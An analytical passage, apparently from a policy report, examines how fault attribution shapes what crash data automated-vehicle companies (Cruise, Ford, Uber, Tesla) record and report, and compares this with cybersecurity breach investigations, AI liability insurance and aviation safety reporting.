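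NHTSA investigated rear-end collisions involving Cruise vehicles by examining how those vehicles braked, whereas a claims handler applying the usual presumption would have blamed the people behind. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), which summarizes the closed case, counts 7,632 occasions on which Cruise's software commanded hard braking. Investigators selected these by criteria such as the rate of deceleration, "without regard to the appropriateness of the braking", and many of them may have been justified. The investigators concluded that Cruise vehicles had contributed to ten crashes, four of which involved vulnerable road users, such as cyclists, and caused injuries.

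There were therefore about 760 hard-braking events for every crash that NHTSA found Cruise had contributed to. Someone with only the crash reports would have had ten cases to learn from, and possibly none if the reports covered only crashes blamed on Cruise.

Cruise filed a recall covering all 1,194 vehicles in its US fleet in August 2024, and NHTSA closed its investigation on 20 August. The recall report describes several causes. The software could wrongly predict the movements of a car following closely, lose sensor precision because that car was so near, or react to a supposed danger ahead that was unrelated to the car behind. Cruise fixed this by changing how the software perceived its surroundings, predicted other road users' movements and planned its own.

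Cruise disputed that a recall was necessary. It gave NHTSA data indicating that its vehicles braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers do, and that software updates had already made such braking rarer. Silicon Republic's *Cruise recalls nearly 1,200 robotaxis to resolve US probe* quotes the company as saying that it wanted to end the investigation and build trust. Even if Cruise was right about human drivers, its vehicles could still have a fault that its engineers could fix, and the engineers did reduce the problem.

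The case is weaker evidence about what Cruise would have done by itself. It made the updates during 2023 and while its operations were suspended after a serious crash that October. NHTSA was investigating throughout this period. Cruise's engineers may have been working on the braking anyway, or the agency's questions may have prompted them to, and the public documents do not establish which. The documents show that the reports reached NHTSA because companies then had to report crashes regardless of who hit whom.

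### Emergency vehicles and other problems without a crash

Even a complete count of crashes can miss a serious fault. In July 2026 NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to the industry about a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with police, firefighters and ambulance crews. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) reports that the vehicles had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. Morrison called the inability to handle such scenes "a functional insufficiency".

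The agency did not identify the incidents or the companies, so outsiders cannot trace each case to its source. Most of the publicly known examples came from bystanders. Local media reported that a Waymo in Dallas had partly blocked fire trucks' route to a burning apartment building in late May. Videos reportedly showed other Waymos blocking an ambulance and driving through a police scene. One exception came from Zoox, which itself reported that one of its vehicles had driven into a fire scene that June.

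A robotaxi that delays an ambulance by two minutes may do more harm than one that dents a bumper, but the Standing General Order would not normally produce a report of the delay, because it covers only crashes. An insurance claim is also unlikely, because the robotaxi hit nothing. NHTSA accepts reports from anyone who witnesses a problem with an automated vehicle, but this depends on witnesses knowing where to send them.

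NHTSA had recognised this danger years earlier, when it opened the Cruise investigation and warned that stalled vehicles could obstruct emergency vehicles as well as other traffic (NHTSA, 2022). At the end of the investigation, it noted that none of the stalled vehicles it had reviewed had led to a crash or an injury, and that the risk depended on where a vehicle stopped. This was a fair description of its evidence, but measuring the danger of a stalled car by crashes will tend to underestimate the danger to a patient waiting for an ambulance.

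Other faults have been found without a collision. Bloomberg reports in *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (Claims Journal, 2026) that Waymo recalled thousands of vehicles after some drove through construction zones at speed. Its cars had also repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. Morrison said NHTSA was planning requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road, with tests to measure their performance. Such tests could find a fault before it causes a crash, but only in situations the regulator thinks to include.

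The Cruise and Zoox investigations show that a crash that looks like someone else's fault can reveal a fault in an automated system, but they cannot show how often developers overlook such faults. Both cases became public because a regulator investigated. A company might leave no public record whether it studied a rear-end collision and corrected its software or closed the file once the other driver's insurer had paid. To find out which it did, someone would need to see which crashes the company had investigated and what it had done with the recordings.

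## What crash investigations and lawsuits found about missing records

Crash investigators and courts can sometimes discover what a company's records leave out, because they can demand the records and compare them with police video, phone data and parts from the wreck. They have done so for two fatal Ford crashes in 2024, an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018, a Tesla that killed a bystander in 2019 and a Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian in 2023. Each case involved a person who could be blamed, often with good reason.

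### Two crashes that Ford heard about late

On 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E hit a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane of a motorway in San Antonio, Texas, and killed the Honda's driver. Eight days later, another Mach-E hit two stationary cars in a motorway work zone in Philadelphia and killed both of their drivers. The Fords were travelling at about 75 and 72 miles an hour, and both were using BlueCruise, a Level 2 driver assistance system that allows hands-free driving on certain motorways. Neither the drivers nor the systems braked or steered away.

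In both crashes, police had drivers' conduct to investigate. In Philadelphia, the Ford's driver had been drinking and was going 27 miles an hour over the limit. Newsday (2026) reported that she faced a charge of DUI homicide and that no trial date had been set. In San Antonio, officers saw no sign that the Ford's driver was drunk, but the Honda's driver had a blood alcohol level about four times the Texas standard for presuming impairment.

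The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) also examined the cars and the manufacturer. Its *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026) describes how Ford learned of each crash. Ford's staff monitor an online forum for Mach-E owners, and on 8 March, 13 days after the crash, they saw a post there by the San Antonio driver. Ford obtained the police report and notified NHTSA the next day.

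Ford took longer to learn of the Philadelphia crash. On 2 April, a state police officer investigating the crash asked the NTSB whether the agency had any experience with BlueCruise. NTSB investigators then contacted Ford, which first heard of the crash on 4 April, a month after it happened. Ford does not seem to have broken the reporting rule in either case, because the deadline runs from the day a company receives notice.

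Those two reports led NHTSA to start investigating BlueCruise later that month. If the driver had not written about his crash online and the officer had not asked about BlueCruise, the agency might have started much later or not at all.

### What the Fords recorded

Both cars had been sending data to Ford, which ran several telematics programmes to evaluate BlueCruise. One programme recorded speed, location and system status every second on approved roads. In San Antonio its data ended five and a half minutes before the crash, and in Philadelphia it captured none of the trip. Another programme recorded changes in the driver monitoring system, such as an alert to look at the road. Its last entries came six seconds before the San Antonio crash and 23 seconds before the one in Philadelphia. Neither programme transmitted whether an airbag had inflated, so Ford could not learn from either one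 that the trip had ended in a crash.

The cars also had 911 Assist, which uses the driver's phone to call the emergency services after a crash. It is off by default, and the San Antonio car made no call. The Philadelphia car began calling about two seconds after the impact, with a recorded message that it had been in a frontal crash and its airbags had inflated. Ford collected data about this call through a separate programme, but the data did not include whether BlueCruise was on.

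Ford therefore seems to have held the evidence of a reportable crash in two separate datasets. One showed an automatic crash call, and the other showed hands-free BlueCruise in use 23 seconds earlier, inside the reporting order's 30-second window. Matching the two could have revealed the crash weeks before the officer asked about it. I infer this from details in the NTSB's report, which does not establish how quickly each dataset reached Ford. Ford also removes the details that identify a vehicle for routine analysis, although it can link the data back to the vehicle for an investigation.

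The recorders inside the cars also missed data. The airbag module in each car saved five seconds of speed, braking and steering data, as federal rules specify, but those rules do not cover driver assistance. A separate module for BlueCruise was supposed to save what the sensors had detected, how confident the system was and a few camera images. It saved nothing about the San Antonio crash. Ford suggested a sudden loss of power, but police video showed the car's hazard lights flashing afterwards, and the NTSB could not determine why the data was missing.

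In Philadelphia this module worked, but Ford had designed it to keep only the last two seconds before a crash. Another car had just swerved around the stopped vehicles, and two seconds of data was not enough to show whether that car had blocked the Ford's view of them. Ford had also chosen not to record whether drivers were using a feature that adjusts the car's speed to the speed limit, so the NTSB had to infer from the car's speed that the feature was off.

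Investigators needed Ford's help to retrieve and decrypt much of this data, and Ford needed a special tool from a supplier. Without Ford's help, according to the NTSB, neither the agency's staff nor the police could even have established that BlueCruise was engaged.

### Drivers whom the system rated as attentive

In both cars, the driver monitoring system rated the driver as attentive during the last five seconds. It issued an alert only after a driver looked away from the road for five continuous seconds, and a 0.2-second glance back was enough to restart the count. The San Antonio driver spent about four of his last five seconds looking at the central screen, where he was following directions to a charging station. He looked up briefly between glances, so the system gave no alert in that time.

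The Philadelphia driver appeared to be facing forwards. A camera image from two seconds before the crash showed her holding a dark object, probably a phone, near the top of the steering wheel. Investigators had another person sit in the same position in another Mach-E and look at a phone held in the same place. The system classified him as looking through the windscreen.

The NTSB could find these flaws because the modules had stored the direction of each glance and a photograph, not just the overall rating. The rating alone would have indicated that two attentive drivers inexplicably failed to brake. It would have been a poor basis for judging the drivers, and Ford's engineers could not have learned from it that their system missed a phone.

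The investigation also found that the cruise control did not slow the cars down because Ford had programmed it to ignore stationary vehicles at high speed. The NTSB gives the cut-off as 65 miles an hour and NHTSA as 62. The sensors might mistake a sign or a bridge for a car and trigger needless braking, much as the invented robotaxi braked for steam, so Ford accepted a greater risk of missing a real obstacle. The owner's manual did not mention the cut-off. The cars' separate emergency braking system did not activate either. Ford said it would not expect current systems of this kind to recognise a stationary car with enough confidence at night and at motorway speeds.

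For *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025), NHTSA gathered 32 crashes and 2,004 reports without a crash involving Ford's driver assistance systems. It found a pattern of complaints in the non-crash reports that the cruise control had not responded to a stopped or slow vehicle, often forcing the driver to brake hard. Many of the 2,004 reports may concern other problems, but NHTSA considered several of them near misses that resembled the fatal crashes. The reporting order would not have brought in any of these reports.

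### How manufacturers find out about crashes

Ford filed 35 reports of Level 2 crashes between July 2021 and December 2025. The NTSB sorted them by how Ford had learned of each one:

| Source | July 2021 to May 2024 | June 2024 to December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Driver or driver's representative | 7 | 9 |
| Owner's complaint to NHTSA | 1 | 1 |
| Telematics | 1 | 1 |
| NTSB inquiry | 1 | 0 |
| Ford's search of social media | 1 | 0 |
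| Another developer of automated driving | 0 | 1 |
| Ford's own testing | 0 | 1 |
| Unknown | 6 | 5 |
| Total | 17 | 18 |

Telematics was the source of only two of the 35 reports. One came from Ford's test of a system still in development, and the description of the other indicates that the driver told Ford about the crash. Ford may not have discovered any customer's crash through telematics, unless some of the reports with an unknown source came from it. The second column covers the period after the two fatal crashes and contains no evidence that Ford had become better at detecting crashes.

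Ford told the NTSB that at least 92 percent of the incidents it screens come through a company that runs its insurance service programme. About 8 to 14 percent of all incoming incidents look relevant enough to investigate further. Ford does not have to decide who was at fault before it screens a case, but crashes that lead to an insurance matter are more likely to be screened, so Ford's detection depends partly on claims.

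Tesla, which detects crashes very differently, filed 2,439 reports in the same period, about 85 percent of the total for all manufacturers. About 83 percent of those reports listed telematics as the source. The next two manufacturers filed 99 and 60 reports, and the other 17 filed a few dozen at most. The NTSB concluded that the federal database probably does not reflect the full extent of Level 2 crashes.

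Differences in telematics cannot explain the whole gap. Without the reports that came from telematics, Tesla would still have filed about 415, four times as many as the next manufacturer. Its drivers may use driver assistance more, or its system may crash more often. But Ford also filed few reports for the size of its fleet. In 2024, the company told NHTSA that about 2.5 million of its vehicles had some form of Level 2 assistance.

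### Ford's reply and the recommendations

The NTSB named the drivers' failure to respond as the probable cause of both crashes and traced that failure partly to overreliance on the automation. But it also examined the system's design in detail. In San Antonio, it listed the system's inability to detect and respond to the Honda as a contributing factor. In Philadelphia, it listed the driver's speed and Ford's poor integration of its speed control with BlueCruise.

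In a statement to CarPro, Ford focused on other parts of the findings. It said the NTSB had "found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" and called alcohol a key factor in the crashes. The claim about alcohol fits the Philadelphia crash better than the one in San Antonio, where the drunk driver was in the stationary Honda. The NTSB found only that his impairment might have contributed to the car being there.

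Investigators listed deficiencies in how Ford had implemented BlueCruise, but they did not identify a broken part that caused either crash. For example, drivers could switch off emergency braking while using BlueCruise and could set a cruising speed of up to 20 miles an hour above the limit. These features worked as Ford intended, so a company that studies only malfunctions would overlook them, even though changing them might prevent a crash.

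The NTSB recommended that Ford change both features and improve its driver monitoring, but only in new vehicles. CBT News reports that the board believes the crashes would still have happened with an updated version of BlueCruise. Shepardson reported in March 2026 that NHTSA, which decides whether a vehicle has a safety defect, had three pending investigations of BlueCruise.

In letters sent in April, the NTSB (2026) made two further recommendations to address the missing records. It asked NHTSA to require new cars with Level 2 systems to notify the manufacturer automatically of any crash that meets the reporting criteria. It also asked for event data recorders to store whether the system was available and engaged, what alerts it gave and what faults it had. Such a recorder would have shown, without Ford's help, whether BlueCruise was on, though not necessarily what the sensors detected.

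The National Transportation Safety Board can recommend changes but not require them, and it has made similar requests before. In 2017, after a fatal Tesla crash in Williston, Florida, it asked the Department of Transportation to define what data automated vehicles should record, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to make manufacturers record them. The board closed those recommendations in 2026 with the status "Unacceptable Action". NHTSA had planned to propose adding driver assistance data to event data recorders, but dropped the plan in 2025. Since 2022, the European Union has required recorders in new car models to store the status of all safety and accident-avoidance systems.

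### Uber's unwatched videos

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had an automated driving system and a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez. After watching video of the crash, Tempe's police chief initially told a newspaper that Uber was probably not at fault, because Herzberg had stepped out of the shadows. Police investigators later found that Vasquez's phone had been streaming a television programme and that an attentive driver could have avoided the crash.

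In March 2019 a county prosecutor announced that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide the following year. Her lawyers said she had only been listening to the programme and had been looking at work messages on another phone. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. People often cite her as an example of Elish's moral crumple zone, although her controls worked and she would have had enough time to use them if she had been watching the road.

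Despite the prosecutor's decision, the NTSB completed its own full inquiry and published its findings in November 2019. Uber's car had recorded its sensor data, the software's decisions and video of the driver. The software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each time it discarded the history of her movements that it needed to predict her path. It did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. When it identified an imminent collision, 1.2 seconds before impact, it waited a second before responding, a delay Uber had added to avoid reacting to false alarms. Uber had also disabled the car's original emergency braking while its own system was driving.

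The NTSB still gave Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and poor supervision of its safety drivers as contributing factors and attributed both to an inadequate safety culture. Uber had no safety division or dedicated safety manager, and it had recently removed the second person from its test cars. A camera in each car filmed the driver, but managers rarely watched the videos, which could have shown them before the crash that drivers were looking away from the road.

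The investigators also counted 37 earlier crashes of Uber's test cars in automated mode, between September 2016 and March 2018. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the Uber. A company that studied only the crashes in which its own car hit something would have had at most four, so a list of crashes blamed on the software would probably have given Uber little warning. Nothing in the public record suggests that Uber selected crashes this way, and even all 37 might not have revealed the problem with pedestrians.

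After the crash, Uber removed the one-second delay, kept the original emergency braking on, put a second person back in the car and began monitoring drivers in real time. Engineers then ran the new software on the recordings from the crash, which they could do only because the sensor data had survived. The software identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking more than four seconds before it.

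### The data Tesla said it did not have

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, a Level 2 system, in Key Largo, Florida. He had dropped his phone. He drove through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), and hit a parked Chevrolet. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the Chevrolet. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

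Tesla argued that McGee was entirely at fault, but in August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put 33 percent of the blame on Tesla, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2025). The jury valued the victims' losses at about $129 million, making Tesla's share about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. The percentage of fault therefore determined less than a fifth of what Tesla had to pay.

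The claimants asked Tesla for the data the car recorded before the crash. According to Thadani and Siddiqui, in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, the company replied that it did not have them. The claimants' lawyers then turned to greentheonly, a hacker experienced in recovering data from damaged Teslas. FlowingData (2025), quoting the same Washington Post article, reports that he opened a copy of the Autopilot unit's memory and within minutes found the data, which the system had marked for deletion. He also found confirmation that Tesla had received them. Tesla later told the court that the data had been on its servers.

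The claimants used the data to reconstruct what the car had detected before the collision, including pedestrians and how far away they were. According to ITC.ua, Tesla's lawyer Joel Smith admitted that the company had been "clumsy" but denied that it had hidden anything. He said Tesla had believed it did not have the data and then discovered that it did.

That explanation is possible, since a large company can lose track of a file and a poor search can look much like concealment from outside. But Tesla could act quickly when its data suggested that a driver was at fault. In March 2018, a Tesla using Autopilot crashed in Mountain View, California, killing its driver. A week later, the company announced that he had received warnings earlier in the drive and that the car had not detected his hands on the wheel. Fortune (2018) reports that the NTSB objected to Tesla releasing information during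 its investigation, though it also called Tesla extremely cooperative in helping with vehicle data. The two crashes happened 13 months apart. The contrast in Tesla's responses is hard to ignore, but it does not establish a policy of releasing only favourable data, and Tesla was answering different people in each case.

Tesla had a considerable incentive to lose such data, because each percentage point of fault assigned to it added about $1.3 million to the compensation it owed, before any punitive damages. But not producing the data was also risky, since a jury may distrust a company if its opponents find data the company said it didn't have.

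The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. In July, several groups filed briefs supporting Tesla. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the punitive award has no legal basis, partly because the jury found the driver primarily responsible. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending, and the court appears not to have ruled by early December.

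If the court accepted that a driver's larger share of fault rules out punitive damages, manufacturers of Level 2 systems would have less to fear from their own logs and might investigate more freely. But they would also lose less if a log they had failed to produce later turned up, so the ruling could make safety data better or worse.

The verdict ordered Tesla to pay damages but did not require any change to the car. Tesla had already recalled about two million vehicles in December 2023 to strengthen Autopilot's checks on driver attention, after an investigation by NHTSA, not because of the lawsuit.

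### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which braked but hit her and stopped. The robotaxi's software then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise's first public statements focused on the hit-and-run driver and on how quickly the robotaxi had braked. That driver had caused the first collision, but Cruise did not mention the dragging in those statements, in the report it sent to NHTSA the next day, or in the follow-up it filed ten days after the crash.

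Cruise had recorded the dragging on video. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to examine its conduct, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the day after the accident. Senior managers had been preoccupied with correcting news reports that blamed the robotaxi for the accident. They intended to show regulators the full video instead of describing what happened, but connection problems interrupted some of the showings and nobody pointed out the dragging. The firm did not find that the evidence established an intent to deceive. But Cruise was paying for the inquiry, and it later admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation.

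California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, partly because it believed the company had misrepresented the safety of its vehicles. Cruise agreed to small financial penalties: $112,500 to the state's utilities regulator, $1.5 million to NHTSA and a criminal fine of $500,000. Losing the permits and public trust harmed the company much more. Its chief executive resigned in November 2023, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business a year later.

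Cruise recalled 950 vehicles that November and changed the software so that a car would stay where it was after a similar collision. Its engineers had the information they needed for this fix from the start. The omission mainly kept that information from regulators when they had to decide whether the rest of the fleet should stay on the road.

### Did fault rules cause the gaps?

| Case | Whom people blamed first | What happened to the data |
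|---|---|---|
| Ford, 2024 | The drivers | The cars did not record or transmit some of them |
| Uber, 2018 | The pedestrian, then the safety driver | Uber recorded them but rarely watched the videos of its drivers |
| Tesla, 2019 | The driver | Tesla received them but said it did not have them |
| Cruise, 2023 | A hit-and-run driver | Cruise recorded them but left the dragging out of its reports |

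Ford decided what its cars would record and transmit long before the San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes, so judgements about those drivers cannot have caused those gaps. A general expectation that Level 2 drivers will be blamed might still have influenced the design. But liability and reporting rules cannot by themselves explain why Ford does not detect most of its reported crashes through telematics, because Tesla does so under the same rules.

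Cost also doesn't convincingly explain the missing information about airbags. The cars already sent data wirelessly, drivers had to agree to share data before first using BlueCruise, and 911 Assist could already report an inflated airbag. Ford would have had to combine these functions and pay staff to check the alerts, but that expense seems modest for a company of its size. Cost may matter more for high-resolution images and longer recordings.

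Design habit seems to me the most likely explanation. Ford built its telematics to assess how well BlueCruise worked, and nobody appears to have redesigned it when crash reporting became mandatory in 2021. Ford had little reason to redesign it, because the reporting order does not require manufacturers to look for crashes. The NTSB (2026) linked manufacturers' lack of information to the absence of federal recording requirements when it announced its findings. Evidence such as an internal document showing that Ford rejected crash alerts because it expected drivers to be liable could change this assessment, but no such document is public.

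Uber's case is harder to link to fault attribution. The company was already failing to watch its videos before the fatal crash, and the NTSB attributed this to poor safety management. The later blame on Vasquez did not stop Uber from changing its software. Uber had strong reasons to change it, since the company had suspended testing and needed permission and public support to resume. A company under less scrutiny might have dismissed the driver and left the software alone.

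Fault rules gave Tesla a clearer motive to withhold data. The company was telling a jury that the driver was wholly responsible, and a record of what the car had detected could weaken that defence. Even so, Tesla's conduct is consistent with either deliberate concealment or a careless search. The car had already recorded the data and sent them to the company, so fear of liability had not stopped Tesla from collecting them.

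Of the four cases, Cruise offers the best evidence that a judgement about fault affected what a company reported. Its managers were so intent on establishing who had caused the first collision that they neglected to explain the dragging that followed. Yet they seem to have worried more about the press and their permits than about paying damages, and they would have had reason to play down the dragging even if no other driver had been involved. People can conceal something while sincerely believing that someone else was to blame, since the belief makes an omission easier to justify.

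These problems need different remedies. A federal recording requirement would help with the gaps in Ford's records but would not have changed Cruise's report, because Cruise had the video. Giving investigators direct access to the data, with penalties for incomplete reports, might have helped in the Cruise and Tesla cases. Uber needed someone to watch the videos, and neither measure would have ensured that.

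### The crashes that nobody investigates

These cases are not a random sample of crashes. Each involved a death or serious injury, and an investigator or determined lawyers spent months or years on the evidence. A company is also more likely to preserve data after a death, because it can expect a lawsuit. The records of ordinary crashes may therefore have worse gaps. But people write about these cases partly because something went wrong with the records, so such failures may be less common than these cases make them seem.

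Many lawsuits end in settlements, and the public learns much less about the data in a case when the settlement is confidential. *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, describes Tesla's confidential settlement of a case over a fatal 2023 crash in California, in which a Model S hit a parked fire engine. In 2025, a judge had allowed some of the family's claims about misleading statements to go ahead. The article describes a pattern of settling fatal cases shortly before trial. Tesla does not settle all of them, and in 2023 a California jury cleared it in a trial over another fatal crash.

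Outsiders who count known cases of withheld data will similarly miss every case in which the withholding succeeded. The claimants in Florida could prove that the recording existed because they had the car's memory unit and found someone who could read it. If the unit had burned, or if the lawyers had accepted Tesla's first answer, the car would have seemed to have recorded nothing useful.

The sample also leaves out minor collisions that another driver's insurer pays for. According to the economic theory, fault rules should matter most in these collisions.

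## Interviews with companies, and the experience of cybersecurity, medicine and aviation

Court files can show that a company lost a recording or never watched it, but rarely why. Employees who work with the recordings may know the reason. In *My Precious Crash Data*, Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues (2025) interviewed twelve people in the automated vehicle industry to find out why developers so rarely share crash and near-miss data with outsiders.

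### What twelve insiders said about crash data

The interviews took place in 2023, lasted 50 to 90 minutes and covered twelve organisations. Most interviewees were engineers or researchers at carmakers, suppliers and self-driving companies, and one was a professor. The interviewers found them through professional contacts because companies guard their intellectual property too closely for open recruitment to work.

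One barrier to sharing data was the work needed to make it usable. Raw recordings have no labels, so anyone studying failed handovers must first define what counts as one and then find examples in an enormous archive. One interviewee said there was no easy way to look up the twenty situations in which a vehicle had struggled most. Another said one company employed 600 to 700 people to label data. Sandhaus and colleagues conclude that this investment makes sharing politically difficult even within a company.

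The other barrier was competition. A rival could use a company's near misses to infer which situations the company's engineers consider dangerous, how its sensors work and where its software fails. Interviewees recognised that this secrecy was wasteful. One said that many companies' cars were repeatedly collecting the same data around the San Francisco Bay Area. Interviewees considered privacy a smaller obstacle because companies can blur faces, and the researchers suspect that companies sometimes use it as an excuse.

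Interviewees also mentioned liability, but only briefly. One said that many rare events involve "technically illegal actions by drivers", and others mentioned drivers looking at their phones. Releasing such recordings would raise the question of who was accountable, and drivers might refuse to let companies collect data. This concern differs from the fear of discoverable findings in the economic model because the recordings could incriminate the company's customers. The problem should be worst in Level 2 cars, whose drivers usually take most of the blame.

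The study mainly supports a rival explanation for missing safety data, which is that trade secrets and the cost of labelling could keep crash recordings from the public even without a fault rule. The interviews also support the earlier objection that engineers want this data no matter who was to blame. Some companies remotely set their cars to record particular situations, such as overtaking in a tunnel, and log every time a driver takes over. One interviewee had reviewed every image a model got wrong to work out why. Sandhaus and colleagues do not describe any team that ignored a crash because another driver had caused it.

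However, the interviews were about sharing data, and a company can collect data without sharing it. None of the interviewees was a lawyer or claims handler, so they might not have known if such colleagues had influenced which crashes reached the engineers. Employees may also find it easier to talk to a researcher about competition than about legal exposure. There were only twelve interviewees, found through referrals and all with a Western perspective, so they cannot represent the whole industry.

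The competitive motive probably applies to other AI developers at least as strongly, because examples of a model's failures can also reveal how the company trained it and how to exploit it. Searching the data also costs money, so a developer may have a record of every failure and still not know about a pattern that nobody has paid to look for.

### Breach investigations without a written report

Cybersecurity provides more direct evidence that fear of lawsuits affects what companies write down. After a data breach, a company usually hires forensic specialists to find out how the attackers got in. In the United States, a law firm often directs this work, hoping to keep it confidential. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, including communications with experts the lawyer needs in order to give that advice. Work-product protection covers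 material prepared because someone expects a lawsuit. Neither reliably protects an investigation whose main purpose is to fix the company's computers.

In 2019, a breach at the bank Capital One exposed the data of 100 million customers. The bank hired a law firm the next day, and together they engaged the security company Mandiant to investigate under the law firm's direction. Mandiant's report described which defences had failed and how to repair them. In 2020, a federal court ordered the bank to give the report to customers who were suing it. The court found that the bank had not shown that the report would have been different if no lawsuit had been likely. It noted that the bank already had a contract with Mandiant before the breach and had shared the report with technical staff and managers.

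A company that wants to prevent another breach has good reasons to hire investigators who already know its systems and to show their report to its engineers. Under this ruling, doing so can make the report easier for opponents to obtain.

*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) is based on 69 interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and others between 2020 and 2022. None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. One lawyer obtained written reports in about 75 percent of cases before the Capital One ruling, but in at most 25 percent afterwards. An investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in fewer than 5 percent of cases.

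Lawyers were more willing to allow a report when the company's security had been good, and less willing when it had been very poor or a lawsuit seemed likely. This practice filters out the breaches for which the company was most to blame, which are probably the ones it most needs to learn from. NHTSA's crash reporting order filters by fault in the opposite direction, since it leaves out some minor crashes in which another vehicle hit the automated one.

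Many lawyers also kept recommendations out of the reports that investigators did write. One explained that if a report listed nine improvements and the client made only three, a later breach that one of the other six could have prevented would look like negligence. Investigators said that without written recommendations, a company's technical staff found it harder to persuade managers to pay for improvements. One investigator warned that short-lived evidence could disappear while questions passed through the lawyers. Insurers almost never received written findings, and they accepted this partly because they would also have to pay for any lawsuit.

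The lawyers had some reasonable arguments for limiting written reports. Early theories about a breach are often wrong, and one lawyer recalled a chief executive who blamed a breach on a computer that was actually compromised after the breach began. Some forensic firms add standard recommendations to sell more services. Many lawyers also thought a spoken briefing was enough. That may be true if the problem is one badly configured server and the person briefed fixes it that week. But one investigator gave the example of a list of 7,000 network addresses to block, which is too long to be useful when read aloud. Staff who remember a briefing may also leave the company.

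Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews cannot establish how common these practices are or exactly what causes them. They did not interview companies' general counsel or measure whether companies without reports suffered more breaches later. Some interviewees also had commercial interests, since forensic firms sell investigations and law firms that specialise in breaches benefit when clients believe a lawyer must be in charge.

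The study found little evidence that the same fear reduced security testing before a breach, even though lawyers find it hard to keep the results of such tests confidential. Most interviewees thought the benefit of preventing an attack far outweighed the risk of creating evidence. Legal fear therefore seems to cause most of its harm after an incident, when a lawsuit is easier to foresee.

The researchers propose protecting a company's analysis of a breach from use in lawsuits while requiring it to disclose specified forensic evidence. In one version, automatic tools would preserve server logs and other files for claimants. If the same rule applied to the robotaxi that braked for steam, the driver behind could obtain the camera images and braking data. The company's engineers could write frankly about the cause without having to give that driver their memo. But small claimants would still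 struggle to interpret the raw data without an expert.

### Will AI insurance repeat the pattern?

Schwarcz and Wolff, who co-wrote the study, have since applied its findings to AI. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025) warns that insurers may avoid collecting detailed accounts of AI incidents if claimants could use them against policyholders. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) adds that lawyers supplied by cyber insurers sometimes do not want a record of which safeguards were in place when an incident happened. Without that record, insurers cannot tell which safeguards work and have no basis for offering discounts to companies that use them.

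Schwarcz and Wolff favour mandatory reporting over greater liability for many AI risks. They make a partial exception for automated vehicles, because crashes are visible and frequent enough for insurers to study. A chatbot's bad advice to a customer, by contrast, might go unnoticed outside the conversation.

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, also expect AI companies and their insurers to suppress forensic findings that could prove negligence. They see "no reason to think AI will be immune" to what happened in cyber insurance. But they think insurers could counteract this by requiring a structured forensic report before settling a major claim. They also ask governments to change liability and discovery rules and to set up an anonymous, voluntary database of AI incidents, modelled on NASA's aviation database. The lead author works for a company that specialises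 in AI insurance, so he has a commercial interest in insurers playing a large role.

The prediction is plausible, but it rests on an analogy between AI developers and breached companies. A breached company is usually defending itself against an outside attacker and brings in specialists for a few weeks. An AI developer is investigating its own product, employs the engineers who built it and can use the findings to improve the next version, so it is likely to keep more raw data. The written explanation of what went wrong seems more at risk than the raw data, because an engineer can fix the software after an unrecorded conversation.

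### Pilots who report their own mistakes

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, and all 92 people aboard died. The crew had misunderstood when their clearance allowed them to descend. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed to pass the warning to TWA.

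The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by inviting pilots to report dangerous situations, but many distrusted an agency that could also suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which cannot punish pilots, took over collecting the reports. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System has since received more than two million reports. NASA analysts remove identifying details before adding a report to the public database, and they send alerts about urgent hazards.

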